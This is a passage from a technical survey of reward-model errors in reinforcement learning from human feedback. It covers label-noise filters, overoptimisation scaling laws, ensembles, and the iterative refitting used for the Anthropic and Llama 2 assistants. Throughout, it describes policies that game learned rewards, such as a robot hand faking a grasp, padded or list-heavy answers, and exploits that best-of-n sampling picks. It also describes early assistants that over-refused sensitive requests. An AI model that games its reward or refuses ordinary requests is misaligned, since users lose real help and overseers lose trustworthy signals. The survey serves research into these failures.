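The correction holds only on average. At e = 0.1, it multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. At e = 0.4, the factors are 3 and 2, so chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* notes that the corrected loss can become negative. For a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling without limit as the reward model agrees more strongly with that label, right or wrong. In the example of 20 behaviours, the chance that at least one is overrated remains 88%, because the formula cannot identify which labels are wrong. The formula also needs the flip rate, which designers rarely know. If their estimate is too low, the margins stay partly shrunken, and if it is too high, the margins are exaggerated.

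*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies a correction of this kind to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The resulting policies won significantly more comparisons against the preferred responses in the data than policies trained with ordinary DPO or with label smoothing. These results concern policies, but they come from a single fit to a fixed set of labels.

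Label smoothing, a common shortcut, replaces the targets 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05. It resembles the 10% allowance, but it softens the label instead of the prediction, so a wrong label keeps influencing the reward model however strong the evidence against it. Lee and colleagues found it ineffective against wrong labels in their experiments with simulated robots.

### Filtering suspect labels

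A 10% error rate may be harmless in some settings, but in B-Pref, policies often did badly when the simulated judge flipped 10% of its labels. In that study, Lee and colleagues asked for labels on pairs about which several reward models disagreed, whereas Ibarz and colleagues chose pairs at random. Mistakes on the disputed pairs may do more damage, but the two studies also differ in their tasks and algorithms.

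Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a filter for this kind of online training on top of PEBBLE. It relies on a regularity in neural networks, which tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual errors. Early in training, a label that the reward model fits badly is therefore more likely to be wrong. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before any labelling, the policy explores as in PEBBLE. The reward model learns to predict the reward for exploring, so that it does not start from random scores.
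2. The judge labels a batch of clips from the policy's behaviour.
3. The system computes the cross-entropy loss for every stored label.
4. It keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold.
5. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, meaning that the reward model gave the recorded winner less than one chance in a thousand. It sets aside the labels in between.
6. The reward model trains on the kept and reversed labels, the policy trains on the new rewards, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

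The threshold follows from assuming that the loss on every correct label is at most a small number r. The reward model then gives the true winner a probability of at least exp(−r). A wrong label names the other clip, so its loss is at least −log(1 − exp(−r)), or roughly −log r + r/2. If r is 0.1, this is about 2.35. Cheng and colleagues take r from the labels trusted at the last update. They also add a margin that grows with the spread of the losses, because correct labels on new behaviour have high losses too. The margin narrows as training goes on.

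The table gives the results when the simulated judge flipped 30% of the labels. It lists the true reward for the walking tasks and the share of successful attempts for the two robot-arm tasks.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with label smoothing | PEBBLE without the worst-fitting labels | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 | 425 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 125 | 117 | 295 | 301 |
| Button press | 22.0% | 27.8% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
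| Hammer | 8.6% | 4.2% | 37.6% | 58.5% |

These results are for trained policies, and the gains are large, although runs of the same method varied widely. Filtering did not remove the need for labels. With 500 labels on the walker, RIME's score fell from 909 at a 10% flip rate to 493 at 30%, and doubling the labels to 1,000 raised it only to 741. Without the early training of the reward model, RIME scored only 457 with 1,000 labels.

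RIME's rule can also make reward hacking worse, because it uses the reward model to judge the labels that are needed to correct that model. In the worked example at the start, the reward model overrated behaviour C by one point relative to A. The predicted chance of a judge preferring A was 27%, so the filter would normally keep that label and the refit would correct the error. If the reward model overrated an exploit by 7 points, the predicted chance of the correct label would be below one in a thousand. RIME would then reverse that label and strengthen the exploit. Cheng and colleagues' tests with random flips do not measure how often this happens.

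### Mistakes that depend on the item or the policy

All the remedies so far work best when every label is equally likely to be wrong, but real mistakes cluster in certain kinds of pairs. If a judge errs on more than half of the labels for one kind of pair, the order for that kind reverses, even when the overall flip rate is low. Flip rates below one half can also reverse the order when they differ between comparisons. Suppose judges prefer clip A to a third clip 80% of the time and clip B to the same third clip 95% of the time, but 5% of the labels for A's comparisons are flipped and 30% for B's. A is then recorded as the preferred clip 77% of the time and B 68%, so A appears better than B.

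Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME against such mistakes, mainly in three simulated robot tasks. In one condition, the flips fell on pairs that the current reward model scored almost equally, so the affected pairs changed with every refit. For the running robot HalfCheetah, with 30% of labels flipped, RIME's policies earned 473 when the flips were random and 182 when they fell on these uncertain pairs. With 40% flipped, the scores were 309 and 2. A filter has trouble detecting flips on uncertain pairs because, when the reward model has no clear prediction, a wrong label gets about the same loss as a right one.

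The pattern varied by task. On the walker, at a flip rate of 30%, flips on uncertain pairs did less harm than random flips. But at a flip rate of 10%, flips on uncertain pairs lowered performance more than random ones in 83% of the comparisons across the three tasks. Li and colleagues also ran methods without a filter, including PEBBLE. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the HalfCheetah conditions, 63% of those for the walker and 56% of those for the four-legged robot. SURF, which creates extra labels from its own reward model, often performed worst. Li and colleagues suggest this may amplify the judge's mistakes.

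Clustered mistakes can also do little harm. Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which read both images and text, to judge pairs of images from CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest model got 46% of the labels wrong, close to guessing, but the resulting policy scored −201, where 0 is best, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong label matters little. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, no policy learned the task when the models got 30% to 46% of the labels wrong.

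Cheng and colleagues' test with people may be a similar case. Five students with no training in robotics labelled clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward formula written by experts, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels. Some of the disagreements may have been over pairs of clips that were nearly equal in quality, or may have reflected a different but workable idea of a good backflip. The rate of disagreement alone is therefore a poor guide to how much worse a policy will perform.

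Some disagreement between labels is not error. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators apply different standards, and that the same person may judge a pair differently on another day. A filter treats the less common standard as noise. The paper's reward model instead combines four sub-networks, with weights that depend on the clip. Policies trained with it had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, ahead of those trained with a version of RIME adapted to a fixed set of labels, although no method scored highest on every task. Because the weights don't depend on the annotator, the model must still average two people's opposite labels for the same pair.

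Labels can also change with the policy that helps to produce them, even when the steps being labelled and their correctness stay the same. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. A common way to label a step automatically is to let a language model continue from it several times and call the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. A capable model may repair a wrong step, so that it counts as correct, while a weaker one may fail after a correct step, so that it counts as wrong. With eight continuations, these labels matched human ones for only 61% to 67% of steps.

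Their remedy has two stages. First, another language model looks for continuations that succeed only by correcting the step in question, and counts those as failures. The reward model then trains on the cleaned labels, replaces any label far from its own prediction with that prediction, and trains again. This second stage assumes that few wrong labels remain, so that a large disagreement points to a bad label rather than an error in the reward model. As with RIME, a confident but wrong prediction would replace a correct label.

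### More accurate reward models and better policies

Noise also appears to be common in the data used for chat assistants. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error detector on five public data sets. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the samples in three of them, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These figures are estimates of suspect labels, not confirmed mistakes, and some of the flagged pairs may be ones on which reasonable people disagree.

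Their filter, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for texts of similar meaning. It leaves out a chosen share of the worst-fitting labels, ideally equal to the noise rate. This allows the noise to vary from one item to another, but it assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when noise resembles the pattern of clean labels. The Atari annotators' preference for hitting the ball would be hard to filter out because they applied it repeatedly to similar clips.

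On a safety data set with added noise, SelectiveRM cut the reward model's mean squared error by 36%, from 0.089 to 0.057. Pan and colleagues then trained policies against the reward models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test, from 0.658 to 0.684 on another and from 0.217 to 0.268 on a third. The first two gains were below 4%.

Xie and colleagues' results show a similar gap. Their two stages raised the reward model's score for detecting wrong steps from 30.4 to 57.4 out of 100. When they used the reward model to choose the best of eight solutions from a fixed policy, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, gave 75.8%. Choosing among eight solutions also puts far less pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it, so the experiment does not establish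 whether a policy trained against the cleaner reward model would exploit its remaining errors.

Another option is to do without the reward model. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found that rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry model bunched towards the middle of the scale, and that policies trained on them had much lower returns than policies trained on the true rewards. Their method first trains a network on unlabelled recordings to learn how behaviour unfolds. The network also learns a family of policies, each identified by a vector of a few hundred numbers. The method then uses the comparisons to select a vector and fine-tune the network. They report that it was robust to noisy labels, but it learns from fixed recordings, so no judge sees the new policy's behaviour and corrects it.

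## One fixed reward model and a simulated judge: how far optimisation helps before it harms

Unlike an Atari game, a chat assistant has no score to serve as the true reward, and paying people to judge enough answers to track overoptimisation from start to finish would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of the human judge. They collected labels from it once, fitted a second reward model to those labels and froze it. They then measured how far a policy could optimise against the frozen model before the true reward, as scored by the large model, fell.

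### A reward model as the judge

The simulated judge, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A language model fine-tuned on human demonstrations writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher score gets the label "better". This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 are kept for testing.
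3. A smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trains on the other 90,000.
4. The policy optimises against the smaller reward model, which stays frozen. The gold reward model scores the policy's responses but has no influence on them.

The gold score is the true reward by definition, so Gao and colleagues could measure it for any response at any point. The labels contained no mistakes, so any gap between the two scores had to come from the smaller reward model. The researchers shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

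### Best-of-n and the two curves

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, which changes the policy's weights. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The resulting KL divergence from the starting policy is

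log n − (n − 1) / n

which comes to 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about tornadoes, which had a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts were erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward was

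best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the initial gain and b the harm that builds up with distance. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The slope of the first curve is a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the reward is a²/(4b). The reward returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak. The slope of the second curve is a − b − b log d, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the reward is b × d. It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b).

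The table shows an illustrative case with a = 1 for both methods, b = 0.2 for best-of-n and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL (nats) | Responses needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 0.98 |

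The best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a reward of 1.25 and returns to zero at d = 5. Reaching that second point would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so nobody would do it in practice. The curve is flat near its peak, and drawing 16 times the best number of responses lowers the reward only to 1.20. The second curve peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. A policy in training can keep moving with every update, so it can reach the harmful part of its curve much more easily.

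Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the true reward well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right for very small distances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

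Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare them. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest learned reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence. In summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. Gao and colleagues found best-of-n and reinforcement learning more alike when they plotted true reward against learned reward instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

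### Noise alone does not make the curve fall

Random error in a reward model reduces the benefit of optimisation but need not reverse it. Suppose that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Then, among responses with a given learned reward,

average true reward = learned reward × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

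If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward never falls, however hard the policy optimises.

The measured curves did fall, so this account is incomplete. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that length is always good, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. If they are right, noise mainly lowers a, and errors on unfamiliar responses determine b.

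### What moved the curves in 2022

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With 90,000 labels and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, a and b changed smoothly with the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, b fell as the reward model grew, while a stayed nearly constant. A small fall in b can move the peak a long way. If a = 1, for example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

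More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Extra training on the same labels helped little. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, against 0.693 for guessing, whereas 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655.

The policy's size mattered less than expected. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and true reward was about the same.

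In their experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given distance from its starting point, but did not improve the true reward at that distance. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would have. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings, and ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

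Stopping early can still help when a run would otherwise go far past its peak, as in Ackermann and colleagues' school mathematics experiment. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the harm from a reward model's errors can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, which is how behaviour C took over in the first worked example.

A strong penalty can also stop a policy well before its peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that compared two new stories from the policy and named the better one. The policy then trained directly on these preferences, with a constant beta that acts like the strength of a KL penalty. When they lowered beta from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's best Elo rating under a gold reward model of 32 billion parameters rose from 357 to 1,122. At its best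 rating, the policy with the lowest beta was still less than 1 nat from its start, according to smoothed estimates, so the experiment does not test what a weak penalty does over a longer run.

All these experiments measured distance from a fixed reference policy, unlike those in which Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference during training.

### The 2026 revision of the scaling law

The 2022 results came from GPT-3 models, and they gave no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence in nats, the highest true reward that a policy can gain grows roughly as

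√(the smaller of log M and K)

The argument treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of m draws exceeds the mean by at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so they can support a gain of at most about √(2 log 2M). A separate argument limits the gain from moving the policy K nats to √(2K). Once K exceeds roughly log M, the labels cannot support any further gain from optimisation.

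Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They fitted smaller reward models to the labels and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. The difference between √(log M) and log M was statistically significant only for the larger reward models.

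Labelling more comparisons therefore helps only a little, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern also held with noisy labels. When the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of them changed, and √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation.

This revises the advice from 2022 more than it revises the curves. In both laws, the true reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. The new law describes the best attainable result, which levels off, and gives a rule for when to stop. It does not describe the fall in true reward that follows if the policy keeps optimising against a flawed reward model. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they trained no policy. They also used no human labels.

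Their proof also assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. Refitting breaks this assumption, because the new labels go to responses that the policy has learned to favour. Gao and colleagues had derived a prediction for that case. If k rounds each cover a distance of d / k, and a and b stay the same throughout, the total true reward is

k × (d / k) × (a − b × log(d / k)) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

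Refitting therefore adds b × d × log k to the true reward. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds (k = 4) would raise it from 1.36 to 3.24. They did not test this and expected the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

### Why a small average error does not limit the loss

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training distribution and still lead optimisation to a bad policy. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 responses from the starting policy are ordinary, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores these exactly. The other response is an exploit with a true reward of 0, which the reward model scores as 2. The mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, and the reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-n sampling still picks an exploit whenever there is one among the n responses.

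| Responses drawn | Chance of returning the exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy has two parts. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows as √(n × mean squared error), because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated response. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate, so a better proof could not eliminate the second part.

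A similar result holds for trained policies. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the average error on a policy's own responses is at most

coverage factor × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

The coverage factor is the root mean square, over the training data, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the training data. A policy that always produces the exploit makes it 1,000 times as common as in the training data, so the factor is √(0.001 × 1,000²), or 31.6. The error on the training distribution is √0.004, or 0.063. Their product is 2, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates this policy. The bound is useful when the policy stays close to the training data, but it weakens as the policy moves away.

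The reward model's largest error is more informative than its average error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for best-of-n that depends on the largest error. Designers can't measure this error by testing a sample of responses, because the sample may not contain the response where it occurs.

Huang and colleagues propose another way to choose among the n responses. Above a cutoff, a response's weight grows linearly with its learned reward, instead of exponentially as under a KL penalty. This limits how common any rare response can become. In the example, with a constraint strength of 0.1, the ideal version of the method returns the exploit 1.4% of the time and earns a mean true reward of 0.84. That is below the peak for best-of-n, but the exploit does not come to dominate as more responses are drawn. In their tests on school mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell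 with n under best-of-n, but rose and levelled off under their method.

Experiments with real language models also show that a reward model with higher accuracy on a fixed test set can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a reward model at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better story-writing policy than a later version with 82.3%. They also compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer at once. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size, but the models that answer at once trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds had also been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

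### Ensembles

If errors on unfamiliar responses differ from one reward model to another, several models together may reveal them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean;
- the worst case, meaning the lowest score that any member gives;
- an uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus a constant times the variance between members.

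The table applies these rules to made-up scores from five reward models, with a constant of 0.5.

| Response | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Exploit of one member | 0 | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Unusual, better answer | 3 | 0, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Exploit of all members | 0 | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.7 |

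The mean ranks the first exploit above the ordinary answer because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The two cautious rules reject it, but they also reject the unusual answer, even though it is better than the ordinary one. None of the rules detects an exploit that all the members overrate.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five smaller reward models. The models in each ensemble trained on the same labels and differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of the training data. In half of the experiments, 25% of the labels were wrong, a rate the researchers chose to match typical disagreement between human labellers.

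With clean labels, all three rules gave best-of-n a final true reward about 30% higher than a single reward model did. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to 75%. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 responses, the largest number tested, but the mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering true reward. With a single reward model instead of an ensemble, and with noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

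Disagreement between members helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that some members overrated. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

### The errors that members share

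Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, questioned how far this result extends. They used human preference data instead of labels from a gold reward model, and they varied pretraining as well as fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, which they combined in groups of five. They evaluated the resulting policies with a larger reward model and a separate language model, PaLM 2.

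The reward models in each ensemble had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, including when they were wrong, so ensembles of separately pretrained models did better. When summarising Reddit posts with best-of-n, summaries chosen by the largest reward models beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from separate runs.

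Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found little difference between most ways of combining scores. The mean was usually at or near the top, and taking the lowest score did worse than the other rules. They also point out that training on comparisons allows all of a member's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a constant, which can differ between members. The lowest score is therefore meaningless unless training also pulls the members' scores towards a common zero.

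Even the more varied ensembles left some forms of reward hacking untouched:

- In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

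All five members rewarded these features, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models tend to disagree on close calls but extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from their training data.

Consistent with both studies, Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy that the average reward model from that training procedure would produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1 / √(number of members). The policy approaches the one trained on the true reward if the members' errors average to zero, but if the members share a bias, adding more of them makes the policy follow that bias more closely.

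This also limits how much ensembles can help with label noise. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, and ensemble members may have fitted these errors in different ways. But if labellers consistently prefer copied sentences, as they did in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, every member will learn that preference. All these ensembles were built from a single set of labels, whereas combining reward models from different rounds also brings in labels on different behaviour.

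### What a gold reward model cannot show about human judges

With a gold reward model, researchers can measure how far the learned reward departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. If a gold reward model also rewarded this trick, the experiment would record it as a success. Their own gold reward model made a mistake on the riddle about holes and water, scoring a long-winded answer about potholes (0.55) above the correct answer, "A sponge" (0.48).

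Simulated judges can also understate overoptimisation, because they often resemble the reward models they are meant to check. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the larger reward model used as a judge was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, while PaLM 2 was not. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did.

The story-writing experiment has the same weakness. Its gold reward model was trained on votes for stories posted on Reddit, and it agreed with those votes 79% of the time on stories it had not seen. That agreement is weak evidence of how well it judges stories from a policy trained to raise its scores. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also asked another language model to compare the best policies trained with the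 two kinds of reward model. In 42 of 80 comparisons, it preferred the policy that the gold reward model had ranked higher, which is little better than chance.

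## Chat assistants trained on regular new feedback, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In experiments with a gold reward model, that model's judgements are correct by definition. Companies that build chat assistants have to rely on people, whose judgements can be wrong. Each round of training also changes the behaviour that people need to judge, so the companies regularly collect new judgements, refit the reward model and train another policy.

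### Anthropic's weekly refits, 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it about any task that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two responses.

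The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers also judged a sample of the same pairs themselves, and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. The workers rarely checked facts and often preferred answers with broken web links.

The comparisons came from three successive sources:

| Who wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
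|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model with best-of-n sampling against an early reward model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning and replaced roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly stage lasted about five weeks. In each round, the team trained the best policy it could and gave the crowdworkers access to it. The team then mixed their new comparisons with the existing ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy, both from scratch. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

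The KL penalty did little to restrain these policies. Its strength was 0.001 per nat and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Why high scores were the least reliable

The weekly refits were meant to make the reward model more accurate at comparing high-scoring responses. The difference between two scores predicted people's choices well for typical responses, but less well when both scores were high. Bai and colleagues gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together. The problem grows during training because the policy learns to produce more high-scoring responses.

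To detect exploitation without paying for more labels, the researchers split the comparisons from the first two sources in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the higher score, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. But like an ensemble, this test would miss an error that both reward models had learned from the same workers, such as rewarding broken links.

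Crowdworkers preferred later versions of the policy to earlier ones, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the policy had been trained to add one response to conversations that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' tests, it helped to write the whole conversation, which led to situations that the training prompts had not covered.

Even after the refits, the reward model was less accurate on the newest responses than on the old ones. The final version, fitted to data from all three sources, correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the starting model, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the weekly policies.

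Crowdworkers clearly preferred the weekly policies to earlier ones, but the weekly policies had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They fitted one reward model to 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model and another to about 15,000 from each of the three sources, then trained a policy on each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the reward model fitted to the mixed data.

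This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's output. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly refits, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-n stage. The workforce also changed during the project, so the later labels may have been more careful. Crowdworkers also judged the result, so any bias shared by the labelers and the judges would appear as an improvement.

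Some early policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this. In the harmfulness conversations, workers had always picked the worse response, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal could therefore earn a very high score. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers for the best response in future.

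### The five rounds of Llama 2

Meta ran the loop on a larger scale for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model and said how much better their choice was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these labels in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy.

Its researchers collected labels on outputs from the latest policies before training the next one, so that distribution shift would not make the reward model inaccurate. They also kept older public data in the mixture, which had not hurt accuracy and which they thought might make reward hacking harder.

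In the early rounds, the policy trained on responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and Meta added PPO only towards the end. The third version trained only on responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, Meta included the best responses from all earlier versions in the training data. Its researchers reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures. Later controlled experiments have compared ways of carrying data and policies from one round to the next.

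To check for reward hacking, Meta also scored the policies with a separate reward model fitted to public data. The two models' scores did not diverge, and the researchers suggested the repeated updates might be why. They did not train a policy for as long on a frozen reward model, so this explanation is untested.

### Refitting in Meta's recent chat products

More recent work at Meta follows the same pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed these versions between January 2024 and April 2025. In each cycle, trained annotators compare responses in recent conversations, and Meta refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. It then trains a new policy and tests it against the current one for a week on randomly assigned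 users.

The researchers tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from live chats between annotators and characters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Reward model fitted to data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| 18 October 2024 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
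| 18 November 2024 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
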